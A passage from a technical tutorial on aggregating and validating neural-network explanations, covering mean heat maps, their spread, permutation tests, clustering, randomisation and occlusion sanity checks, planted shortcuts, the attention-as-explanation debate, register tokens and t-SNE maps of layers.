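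Dividing each map by its maximum hides how strong the evidence is and favours maps with large bright areas. A map with four cells at 1 adds four times as much to the mean map as one with a single cell at 1. Dividing each map by its sum avoids this bias. Attention weights from a single layer need neither treatment, since each row already sums to one. Stretching them to run from 0 to 1 can exaggerate tiny differences into full contrast when a row is nearly uniform, with all 196 patches weighted close to 0.005.

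Papers also differ in how they colour the averaged maps. Böhle and colleagues colour all their group means on one scale, taken from the patients' mean map, so groups with weaker mean maps appear fainter. Tinauer and colleagues display the brightest voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that together hold 40% of the relevance, setting the threshold separately for each mean map. Their figure shows where each map's relevance is concentrated, but not which map has more relevance overall.

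### Reporting the spread

Suppose that half the maps in a group of aligned faces mark only the left eye, with the value 1, and the other half mark only the right eye. The mean map is 0.5 at both eyes, which suggests that the network attends to both eyes in each face, although none of the individual maps mark both.

A second map, of the standard deviation at each position, gives a warning:

$$s(p) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(M_i(p)-\bar M(p)\big)^2}.$$

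Here the standard deviation is 0.5 at each eye, the largest possible value for maps that run from 0 to 1. If every map had marked both eyes at 0.5, the mean would be the same but the standard deviation would be zero. However, the standard deviation can't distinguish this group from one in which half the maps mark both eyes and half mark neither, because that group also has a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5 at each eye. Of these statistics, only the correlation between the two eyes differs, at −1 in the first group and +1 in the second. Printing a dozen randomly chosen maps would also make either pattern easy to see.

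Averaging more images does not solve the problem. John and colleagues found that the main pattern of their mean map was visible after 100 random images and practically unchanged after 1,000, which they take as a sign that face networks consistently rely on a few features. But the mean of any group stabilizes as the group grows. In the two-eye example, its standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.05 for 100 images and 0.016 for 1,000, even though the maps disagree completely. A stable mean shows that the sample is large enough to estimate the mean, but not whether any single map resembles it.

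John and colleagues also treat the variation between individual maps mainly as a nuisance caused by pose and lighting, which averaging removes. Some of it surely is, but Böhle and colleagues looked at patients with an Alzheimer's score above 90% and picked out the two whose maps differed most. One map was concentrated in the temporal lobe and the other largely in frontal areas. They suggest such differences may reflect subtypes or stages of the disease. If so, averaging would remove the most interesting part of the result.

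### A brain-imaging study of women and men

Klingenberg, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Higher performance for women than men in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease detection*, went through most of these steps. They selected 432 people, 306 healthy and 126 with Alzheimer's, including equal numbers of women and men of matching ages. They registered all the scans to a standard brain and trained a convolutional network five times on each of ten random divisions of the data, which gave 50 networks. The networks' balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on patients and on healthy people) was 87.6% for women and 79.1% for men.

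The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the Alzheimer's score back through the network's layers and divides it among the voxels. Klingenberg and colleagues averaged the maps over all subjects and all 50 networks, separately for female patients, male patients, healthy women and healthy men. The patients' mean maps showed high relevance around the hippocampus, other parts of the temporal lobe and the lateral ventricles, while the healthy people's showed little relevance anywhere. Klingenberg and colleagues saw no clear difference between the mean maps for women and men.

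Relevance, however, varied more among men than among women. For each brain region, Klingenberg and colleagues divided a patient's total relevance by the number of voxels, since larger regions otherwise collect more relevance because of their size. The coefficient of variation of this density (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 10% to 30% larger for men. They connect this with evidence that Alzheimer's disease takes more varied forms in men.

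Differences in class score may explain at least part of the greater variation among the men's maps. The relevance in a map adds up to the class score, so a patient with a low score has a faint map everywhere. The networks recognised 83.8% of the female patients but only 71.1% of the male patients, so the men's scores may well have varied more. That alone would raise the coefficient of variation in every region, even if all the men had the same pattern of relevance. Dividing each map by its total before computing the spread would separate differences in score from differences in pattern. It would also help interpret the finding that relevance was higher for women in all the regions, which Klingenberg and colleagues attribute to the networks' greater confidence.

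Registration can also mislead, as it did for one male patient whose ventricles were so enlarged that their borders lay outside the brain atlas's ventricle region. The heat map followed the actual borders, but the region-by-region count probably assigned that relevance to the neighbouring cingulate gyrus.

The mean map over 50 networks shows what this kind of training tends to produce. An auditor assessing one network needs the mean of that network's own maps.

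Registering scans to a standard brain also lets researchers compare heat maps with earlier findings. Wang, Honnorat and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Deep Learning Interpretability in Alzheimer's Disease Research*, compared them with a map of regions that 77 earlier studies had found to be affected by the disease. They measured agreement with the Dice overlap, which is 0 for separate regions and 1 for identical ones. Three heat-map methods scored between 0.50 and 0.55, compared with 0.36 for a linear model. The heat maps therefore highlight medically plausible regions, but this overlap doesn't show whether the network depends on them.

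### Testing a difference by shuffling the labels

Judging mean maps by eye is unreliable. Tinauer and colleagues report that the mean maps looked very similar for networks trained on ordinary scans and networks trained on black-and-white versions, both with the skull removed. But the correlation between the heat maps of matching networks was only 0.51 to 0.58.

A shuffling test, usually called a permutation test, asks how often a difference as large as the observed one would arise if the group labels meant nothing. Take the value of the map in one region for four patients from each of two hospitals:

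- Hospital 1: 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 (mean 0.7)
- Hospital 2: 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 (mean 0.4)

The group means differ by 0.3, which looks large in a figure. There are 70 ways to divide eight patients into two groups of four, and in eight of them, including the actual one, the means differ by at least 0.3 in either direction. The p-value is therefore 8/70, or about 0.11.

Even if the two hospitals' values did not overlap, the p-value could not fall below 2/70, or 0.03. With three patients per group it could not fall below 2/20, or 0.10, so no result would pass the usual 0.05 threshold. For larger groups the computer draws random shuffles instead of listing them all. If 149 out of 9,999 shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is $(149+1)/(9999+1) = 0.015$, where the added ones count the actual labelling.

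Testing every cell of a map requires a correction, because on a 14 by 14 grid about ten of the 196 cells would pass the 0.05 threshold by chance alone. The analyst shuffles whole maps and records the largest difference anywhere on the grid for each shuffle. A cell counts as different only if its observed difference exceeds this largest difference in 95% of the shuffles. If some cells vary much more than others, dividing each difference by its standard error first keeps the noisiest cells from setting the threshold for all the rest.

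A permutation test should shuffle labels across people rather than images, because treating six scans of one patient as six independent cases makes the p-value too small. In Klingenberg and colleagues' data, one person can have maps from many networks, so each person's maps would have to be averaged before shuffling.

A small p-value shows that the maps differ between the groups, but not why. For example, two hospitals may have different scanners, and women and men in a photograph collection may differ in age or pose. An analyst who knows of such a difference can remove its influence by shuffling only among patients scanned on the same type of machine, or among people of similar age.

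### Clustering the explanations

When the maps fall into distinct types, reporting each type with the share of inputs it covers is more informative than reporting one mean. Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019), in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, developed a method for this called global attribution mapping (GAM), designed for data with named features, such as credit applications. For each input, GAM lists the absolute value of every feature's contribution to the output and divides the list by its total. It then clusters similar lists and represents each cluster by its medoid, the member with the smallest total distance to the others. Unlike a mean, a medoid is always the explanation of a real input.

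Ibrahim and colleagues first tried GAM on artificial data in which feature A alone determined the class for half the inputs and feature B alone for the other half. Among 2,000 test inputs, it found a cluster of 953 whose medoid gave A a weight of 0.93, and a cluster of 1,047 whose medoid gave B a weight of 0.95. When A determined the class for 75% of the inputs, A's cluster contained 72% of the inputs.

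These results came from LIME, which explains an output by fitting a simple linear model around the input. Integrated gradients, a method that compares each input with a neutral baseline, produced clusters of 610 and 1,390 inputs, which match neither true division. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the cluster sizes varied greatly with the choice of baseline. A statement such as "the network relies on A for 30% of inputs" may therefore depend as much on the explanation method as on the network.

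Fifty-five online workers who saw GAM's explanation of a credit model correctly identified the features that were pure noise in 94% of cases. In a separate group of 55 credit-modelling practitioners, almost equal numbers preferred GAM, preferred an older method or had no preference.

GAM could take registered heat maps as input, because each position has a fixed meaning, but it would need a different distance. One of GAM's two distances adds up a penalty $w_i w_j$ for every pair of features that two explanations rank in opposite orders, where $w_i$ is the product of feature $i$'s weights in the two explanations. Suppose one map marks only the left eye, $(1, 0)$, and another marks only the right eye, $(0, 1)$. Both products are zero, so the distance between these opposite maps is also zero. GAM's other distance has the same flaw, which matters for Grad-CAM maps because they contain many zeros.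 The Euclidean distance between the two example maps is 1.41, so it separates the two types.

Clustering has since reached brain scans: Tinauer and colleagues cluster their relevance maps, with a technique from separate work on finding shortcuts.

### Keeping the mean but showing what it hides

Cherepanov and colleagues use a single map per class and show the variation within the class on that map. They trained a network to recognise which application sent a network packet, with about 5,000 packets per class, and computed a class activation map over the bytes of each packet. In the aggregated map, the colour of each square shows the typical value for one byte, and its size shows how much that value varies. Clicking a square opens a histogram, where the analyst can select some of the packets and compute a new map from those alone.

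Class activation maps contain negative values, which can cancel positive ones in the mean. If a byte counts +5 towards the class in half the packets and −5 in the other half, its mean is zero, the same as for a byte that never matters. A histogram of the byte's values distinguishes the two cases because it shows peaks at +5 and −5. The analyst can also replace the mean with the median or the most frequent value, though these can hide a minority completely. Suppose each map gives marked areas a 1 and the rest a 0. If 60% of maps mark only the left eye and 40% only the right, the means are 0.6 and 0.4, but the medians are 1 and 0.

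The aggregated maps highlighted header fields that a specialist would expect, such as the protocol field, while the encrypted part of the packets appeared irrelevant to every class. Cherepanov and colleagues infer that a network could work without the encrypted bytes, but they don't report training one that way. On a second dataset, about indoor locations, the patterns were too scattered to interpret. At publication, they had planned but not yet carried out a study of whether the aggregated maps help network specialists.

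### Summaries without position

Ordinary photographs cannot be usefully aligned, but they can be compared by what the network responds to rather than where it responds. Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues do this in *Less Is More* (2024) with a method called Discovering Conceptual Network Explanations. It starts with a heat map for each channel of a network. Since the network in their example has about 8,000 channels, they keep the 300 most relevant and condense those channels' maps into ten per image.

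The next step describes each of the ten maps in a way that doesn't depend on position. The method computes the map's similarity to every channel's map of the same image, which gives a list of numbers, one per channel. Two lists can be alike even if the birds face in opposite directions, so clustering the lists from all the images of a class groups, for instance, the maps that mark a white wing patch.

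Kondapaneni and colleagues tested this on five similar bird species, using 60 images of each in which they had outlined the features that an expert guide uses for identification. The method found at most seven clusters per species, and one or two of them matched the outlined features well, such as the yellow belly of the cedar waxwing. Other clusters matched features that the guide describes but nobody had outlined. One of these matched the guide's description of the birds perching at the tips of thin branches. If that cluster does mark branches, the network may be responding to the background, and averaging over unaligned photographs would have blurred this beyond recognition.

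The number of clusters depends on the clustering algorithm's settings, and the algorithm also discards outliers, so rare patterns can disappear. Kondapaneni and colleagues left transformers and further datasets to later work. Their comparison with the guide shows whether the network's features resemble the ones birdwatchers use, but a network could classify birds well with features that no guide mentions.

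## Testing whether an averaged map shows what the network uses

A heat map is plausible if it looks right to someone who knows the subject, and faithful if it matches what the network uses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that a map can be plausible without being faithful. Agreement with a birdwatcher's guide or with earlier studies of Alzheimer's disease is evidence only of plausibility. Testing faithfulness requires changing the network, the image or the training data and checking whether the map or the output changes accordingly. Researchers developed most of these tests for single maps, but they also work for mean maps, with a few extra pitfalls.

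### Randomising the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a heat map that stays the same when the weights are replaced with random numbers can't be showing what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised a trained network's last layer, recomputed the map, randomised the layer before it as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. For Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, this took 17 steps. At each step they compared the new map with the original, using rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

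A method passes if its map changes substantially. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels both passed. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to get finer detail, also failed. It helps to check which version the software computes before averaging "Grad-CAM" maps.

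Grad-CAM's pass is somewhat unclear, because on Inception v3 its SSIM values after randomisation were among the highest, close to those of the two methods that failed. This is probably because Grad-CAM maps are smooth, and SSIM is high wherever two maps are both nearly flat and similarly bright. A report of a pass should therefore name the measure and include some of the maps.

Looking at the maps isn't enough either. Some methods multiply the gradient by the image, so the outline of a bird remains visible even when the gradient is random. In these maps the bird's shape survived several steps of randomisation, while the rank correlation of the signed values fell to zero almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues also show that an edge detector, which involves no network at all, produces pictures much like some heat maps. They explain the resemblance with a tiny network that slides one 3 by 3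 filter $w$ over the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl},$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform area the nine values of $a$ are all the same, so the gradient is constant. Near an edge they differ, and the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

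In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. (Shuffling group labels to compare two mean maps is a different procedure and needs no retraining.) Such a network has learned nothing about the real classes, so its maps should differ from those of the network trained on the true labels. The Grad-CAM maps broke up into disconnected pieces, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant.

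For mean maps, the weight test compares the trained network's map with those of several randomised copies, all averaged over the same images. If the mean map of a set of aligned faces is bright in the middle for every network, the brightness probably comes from the photographs or the architecture.

### Objections to the randomisation test

Passing the test is easy for a map that contains no information. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this from the formula for SSIM, which has the factor

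$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

for two matching patches $A$ and $B$ of the maps. Here $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the patches' variances, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If the maps are independent random noise, the covariance is about zero. With variances of 0.04 and $C = 0.0009$, the factor is $0.0009/0.0809$, or 0.011, so a random-number generator would pass with an almost perfect score. This probably also helps noisy methods such as the plain gradient.

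A faithful map, on the other hand, can appear to fail. If the early layers do not respond to some part of the image, the later layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave that part dark both before and after someone randomises only the later layers. In Binder and colleagues' example, the lake behind a fish stayed irrelevant and the outline of the fish stayed relevant. The same effect occurs in Grad-CAM, because randomising the layers after the chosen one changes the weights $\alpha_k$ but not the channels $A^k$, and the map is zero wherever all the channels are zero, whatever the weights.

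Randomising a layer also changes some networks less than one would expect. ResNet-34 has skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of this network, the scores of the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should change little when randomisation has little effect on the network.

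Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the images. If an image contains only a handwritten digit on a blank background, a map has nothing else to mark, so the maps of a trained and a random network may well be similar and may both be correct. They built a task in which the correct maps differ by adding a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each picture of a digit. They trained one network to identify what had been added and another to identify the digit, and each reached 99% accuracy. Each network's maps marked the object it had learned to identify and differed from those of a random network, even with guided backpropagation. The results were similar for pairs of photographs in which only one determined the label. This evidence weakens the case for rejecting guided backpropagation outright, although it consists of example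 maps rather than measurements over many images. It also suggests a more informative test when images have two sets of labels, which is to train one network on each set and check that the mean maps differ in the expected places.

The randomisation test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a vision transformer, finds low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". This conclusion is too strong, because random noise would also pass the test.

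### Hiding the marked region

A more direct test is to hide the region that the map marks and see how far the class score falls. Let $y(x)$ be the score for image $x$, and $x_{-R}$ the same image with region $R$ hidden. Hiding regions of any kind tends to lower the score, so the drop needs a comparison with $K$ random regions $R_1, \dots, R_K$ of the same size and shape:

$$E = \big[y(x) - y(x_{-R})\big] - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[y(x) - y(x_{-R_k})\big].$$

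If hiding the marked region lowers the score from 6.0 to 2.5 and hiding random regions lowers it by 0.8 on average, then $E = 3.5 - 0.8 = 2.7$. The map passes if the average of $E$ over many images is clearly positive, and fails if that average is close to zero.

Measuring the score is better than measuring the probability. In a network with a single score, a fall from 10 to 6 lowers the probability only from 0.99995 to 0.9975, which is easy to miss.

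To test a mean map of aligned images, the analyst can hide the region marked by the brightest tenth of the map in every image, preferably in images that did not contribute to the mean, and check whether the network's scores fall. The scores can fall even when the mean map matches no individual image. If the network relies on the left eye in half the faces and on the right eye in the rest, the mean map marks both, and hiding both lowers every score. Hiding one eye at a time exposes this, because it lowers the scores for only half the images. The analyst can also hide the brightest tenth of each image's own map. If that lowers the scores much more than hiding the region from the mean map, the mean is a poor guide to individual images.

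Random regions are also a weak comparison. Many of them cover only background, so a map that marked the middle of every photograph would often pass. A harder test is to compare the marked region with a plain disc at the centre, or with the region from another class's mean map.

The main difficulty is that altered images are unlike the training data. A network that has never seen a photograph with a grey rectangle may give a lower score because the image is unusual, not because the evidence is gone. Comparing the result with random rectangles of the same size corrects for part of this, but a rectangle over a face may be more unusual than one over a wall. Even a small mark can lower accuracy, as the white squares did for Birchfield's first network, which was trained without them.

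Binder and colleagues replace the hidden region with a blurred copy, which stays closer to ordinary images. But blurring preserves colour and brightness, so some evidence remains. A network can also use the blur itself as a clue to the class. The practical solution is to repeat the test with two or three fillings and distrust a result that holds for only one. Training the network on images with randomly hidden patches would make such images familiar to it, but the test would then apply to a different network.

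A network may use a region even if hiding it lowers the score only slightly. If either the ears or the whiskers are enough to give a cat a score of 5, hiding the ears leaves the score at 5. Revealing only the ears on a blank image would also give 5, which shows that the network can use them. It therefore helps to test both hiding and revealing regions, as *CAMAL* (2026) does by removing and inserting pixels in order of importance.

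The hiding test can contradict the randomisation test. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation were much better than three gradient-based methods at ranking the regions that affect the output, even though guided backpropagation does badly under randomisation. This may be because objects have strong edges and networks usually rely on the objects, so a map that mostly traces edges still highlights regions that affect the output. Such a map would pass the hiding test for photographs of single objects, but it could not reveal that a network relies on a smooth background.

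### Planting a shortcut

An auditor often wants to know whether a network relies on something nobody has thought of. To test whether heat maps help, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks to rely on shortcuts they had planted. The networks sorted hand X-rays into five age groups, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and dog photographs into ten breeds. The researchers gave the training images of one class a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

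They then checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. They added the shortcut to images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to other classes, and measured how often the prediction changed to the shortcut's class. They classified a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% of predictions changed, and as normal if fewer than 10% changed for every shortcut and class.

The study covered four kinds of heat map: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (the average of the gradient maps of 50 noisy copies of one image), integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM was not among them, so the results apply to it only by analogy. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity with SSIM, treating 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. For the hand X-rays, the results for three of the methods were:

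| What is compared | Shortcut | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network's map and the shortcut's true location | Tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| | Blur | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Shortcut network's and normal network's maps, images without the shortcut | Tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| | Blur | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Shortcut network's and normal network's maps, images with the shortcut | Tag | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
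| | Blur | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

When the image contained the tag, the maps highlighted it reasonably well. They did not highlight the blur, but this result is less certain. Another table in the appendix, with labels that the paper does not define, gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what seems to be the same comparison on the blur network. In any case, a heat map only marks locations. Even if a map were bright all over a blurred background, a reader could not tell whether the network used the blur, the colour or the objects there.

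An auditor who doesn't suspect a shortcut may only look at images without it. For these images, guided backpropagation gave the tag network and the normal network very similar maps, so the auditor would see no sign of the shortcut. The two networks' gradient maps were only weakly similar, but an auditor usually has no normal network for comparison. Two normal networks trained from different starting points might also have maps that differ this much, and the published tables don't include that comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) develops the idea of comparing explanations from networks with and without a shortcut, and argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting an unknown shortcut.

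False alarms were also common. For the dog photographs, the gradient maps of normal networks matched the tag's location with a similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.71 for the networks that relied on the tag. The tag's sharp edges may be enough to make it bright in the maps. Because a mark can be bright even when the network doesn't rely on it, the next step is to remove the mark and check whether the output changes.

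Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They told only some participants about possible shortcuts. Among those who did not know, the median rating for a network with a shortcut was 4 when participants saw only predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The maps may have made people more cautious, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. The median with the maps was also 3 among participants who knew what to look for. Only TCAV, a method that tests for a concept the user names, lowered the median to 2, and only among people who knew about the shortcut. About half the participants said they had little or no familiarity with machine learning, so experienced auditors might do better.

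Anyone who relies on mean maps can run a similar test on their own data by adding a mark to one class, retraining, confirming that the network relies on the mark, and checking whether a colleague who doesn't know about it can find it in the mean maps. The maps should explain the score for the marked class and come from images that contain the mark. The mean depends on how often the mark appears in the same place. If each map has the value 1 at the mark and the mark is always in the same corner, the mean there is 1. If the mark appears equally often in 20 different places, the mean at each is 0.05, as it is for a fixed mark that is present in only 5% of the images. Passing the test with a fixed mark is therefore weak evidence that mean maps would reveal shortcuts that move, are rare or have no clear outline.

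### Whether attention weights explain outputs

A separate dispute about attention weights began with models of text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks that read a text word by word in both directions and produce a list of numbers $h_t$ for each word. An attention layer gives each word a weight $\alpha_t$, and the output depends on the weighted sum $\sum_t \alpha_t h_t$. They argue that if attention explained the output, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and changing the weights should change the output.

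Neither held consistently. For film reviews, the rank correlation between the attention weights and the gradient averaged 0.37. For messages from two newsgroups, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. In simpler networks that processed each word separately, all these correlations were about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspect that the recurrent networks have lower correlations because $h_t$ contains information about the whole text, not just word $t$. The same concern applies to the later layers of a transformer.

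They also searched for alternative weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the output by at most 0.01, and often found weights that were almost completely different. For one negative film review, the original weights stressed "waste" and the alternative weights stressed "was", with the same output. This is possible because different weights can produce the same average. Suppose three words have scores of −5, −4 and −3, and the output depends on their weighted average. Putting all the attention on the second word gives −4, but so does splitting it equally between the first and third. In a task of recognising diabetes from hospital records, however, moving the attention did change the output for positive cases, where a few words probably determine the diagnosis.

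Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlations but reject the argument from alternative weights. The network computes its attention weights with trained parts, and Jain and Wallace did not show that any trained network would produce the alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that attention can be an explanation without being the only one.

They also tested whether attention was needed at all, by training networks with equal weights for all words. F1, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 for diabetes but only from 0.964 to 0.960 for news articles. Where attention contributes so little, one would expect to be able to shuffle it without consequences. In another test, they gave the attention weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes task, its F1 was 0.753 with the original weights,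 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a network they had trained to make similar predictions with different attention. But on a task about anaemia, the alternative weights did as well as the originals (0.932 and 0.931).

The test with the simple network shows that attention tends to pick out informative words, but not that the original network's output depended on them. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), by Serrano and Smith, tested dependence more directly by erasing parts of the attention layer's input, and concluded that attention weights are only "noisy predictors" of importance. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) recounts that multiplying each weight by its gradient gave a better ranking. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes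 a broad comparison, which found that attention agreed with other importance measures when the input was a pair of texts but was not a faithful explanation for single texts.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the dispute, but it has made researchers more cautious. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) considers raw attention unreliable as a causal explanation and notes that people still use it widely for debugging. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) repeats that very different attention can lead to nearly identical predictions. Some researchers now use attention as one part of a larger calculation. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes Grad-SAM, which multiplies attention weights by their positive gradients, much as Chefer and colleagues' rule does. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits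 of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still calls the question contested. It extends the experiments to models that generate text, moving 16% to 24% of the attention and checking whether behaviour changes in the predicted direction.

Other papers test attention one model at a time. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025), on predicting which statutes apply to a court case, removes the sentences with the most attention and checks whether the prediction changes. *CVTA* (2026), on forecasting from irregular measurements, sets the weights of either the three most attended or the three least attended variables to zero and rescales the rest. Removing the least attended variables barely changed the error, which the paper counts as evidence that the attention is faithful.

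That part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. If an attention layer computes the weighted average $\bar v$ of values $v_j$, then removing item $j$ and rescaling the other weights changes the average by

$$\frac{\alpha_j}{1-\alpha_j}\,(\bar v - v_j).$$

The factor in front is 0.001 for a weight of 0.001 and 0.43 for a weight of 0.3. Removing a tiny weight therefore has almost no effect unless $v_j$ is extreme, even if the model depends on that variable in some other way. Deleting the variable from the input, as in the study of statutes, is the better test.

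It is safest to say that a mean map of attention weights shows where the chosen layer collects information. Claiming that the network uses this information requires evidence from gradients or, better, from a test that hides the marked region. If the map comes from a single head, the claim also requires a check that the head matters, because heads with high attention are not always important to the network's performance.

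### Bright patches with no local content

In some vision transformers, the patches with the most attention are in empty sky or on a blank wall. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced this to a few unusual tokens. They measured each token's norm, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. In DINOv2, a large transformer trained without labels, most norms were below 100, but 2.37% of the tokens had norms above 150. These tokens tended to appear where a patch looked much like its neighbours. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, only after about a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. DINOv2's predecessor, DINO, did not have them.

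Darcet and colleagues used probes to find out what the tokens contained. One probe predicted a patch's position correctly for 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones, and another reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens were much more useful for classifying the whole image. From a single randomly chosen token, a probe recognised types of aircraft with 79.1% accuracy if the token had a high norm and 17.1% if it did not. They infer that the network discards the contents of a patch that carries little information and uses its token to store information about the whole image.

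A bright patch of sky can therefore correctly indicate that the network uses that token, even when the network doesn't use the sky. The attention weights may correctly describe the flow of information between tokens, but readers can misread the map because it draws a token's weight at the place where the token started.

To fix this, they added a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and give the network somewhere else to store such information. The high-norm patch tokens disappeared in all three types of transformer they retrained. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 84.3% to 84.8%, and its score on a test of finding objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4. The same score fell slightly for OpenCLIP, a model trained on images and captions, so cleaner maps don't guarantee better performance.

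Since then, at least one newer design, *ViT-5* (2026), has included four registers by default. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by editing the activity of the neurons that create the high-norm tokens. This suits networks already in use, but the resulting map describes the edited network, so an auditor should confirm that its outputs match the original's. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) re-examines Darcet and colleagues' claims across architectures. The cut-off of 150 was specific to DINOv2, but plotting the token norms of any network is easy and shows whether a few are much higher than the rest.

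Language models have a similar problem. They give a few high-norm tokens, called attention sinks, far more attention than seems justified. One reason may be that the attention weights in each row must sum to one, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is useful to the head. If the sink is at the same position in every text, averaging over texts will make that position look most important.

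### Noise and shared bias

Averaging removes some of these faults and preserves others. Suppose that the map of image $i$ is the sum of what the network uses, $u_i(p)$, a bias $b(p)$ that is the same in every map, and random noise $\varepsilon_i(p)$ with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The mean map is then

$$\bar M(p) = \bar u(p) + b(p) + \bar\varepsilon(p),$$

and if the noise is independent from image to image, the standard deviation of $\bar\varepsilon(p)$ is $\sigma/\sqrt n$. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, the noise in a single map is twice as large as the bias and may hide it. In the mean of 100 maps the noise is down to 0.02, but the bias is still 0.1 and now stands out clearly. A smooth, stable mean map can therefore be more misleading than the untidy maps it came from.

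Noise averages out only if it is independent across images, which it may not be in repeated scans of one patient. Noise also turns into bias when the method sets negative values to zero, as Grad-CAM does. If the values at an irrelevant position are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, setting the negative ones to zero raises their mean to $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the bias is 0.08, and averaging more images does not remove it. Averaging the signed values avoids this bias but lets positive and negative evidence cancel.

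The 2022 study of planted shortcuts gives some indirect evidence on averaging. SmoothGrad averages 50 maps of slightly different copies of one image. On the hand X-rays, it located the shortcuts about as well as the plain gradient did (0.66 against 0.65 for the tag, and 0.20 against 0.21 for the blur). On the dog photographs, it located the tag slightly better (0.76 against 0.71). Averaging over different images is a different procedure, but it can't recover a shortcut that none of the individual maps show.

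Averaging does not remove a preference for edges when the images are aligned, or high-norm tokens when the blank background is in the same place in every image. Mean maps from randomised copies of the network roughly show the bias that comes from the images and the architecture. Printing these maps beside the trained network's mean map is better than subtracting them from it, because some of what the maps share may be correct, as Binder and colleagues showed. High-norm tokens emerge only during training, so the randomised maps will not show them, and a mean map of attention weights needs a separate check of the token norms.

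## Making a t-SNE map of a layer

A t-SNE map starts from a table in which each row is the chosen layer's representation of one input. The algorithm uses only the distances between rows to place each input as a dot. The analyst adds labels afterwards by colouring the dots.

### Choosing the layer

In *Probing neural networks with t-SNE, class-specific projections and a guided tour*, Hoyt and Owen (2021) made t-SNE maps at many depths of two networks. The first is a ResNet-50, trained starting from ImageNet weights, that sorts the small grey pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST into ten classes. The second is a 15-layer VGG network, trained from random weights, that sorts the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes of animals and vehicles.

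In the clothing network, which has 177 layers by the software's count, trousers already form a separate group at layer 17. Sandals separate from the other footwear by layer 69, and sneakers from ankle boots by layer 101. T-shirts, pullovers, dresses, coats and shirts separate only at layer 173. Bags, by contrast, form two distant groups up to layer 49, one of bags with a handle well clear of the body and one of clutches and satchels. These groups touch by about layer 91 and seem to have merged by layer 163 or 173. Training did not reward the network for separating the two kinds of bag, and a plot of only the last layer would not show that earlier layers had separated them.

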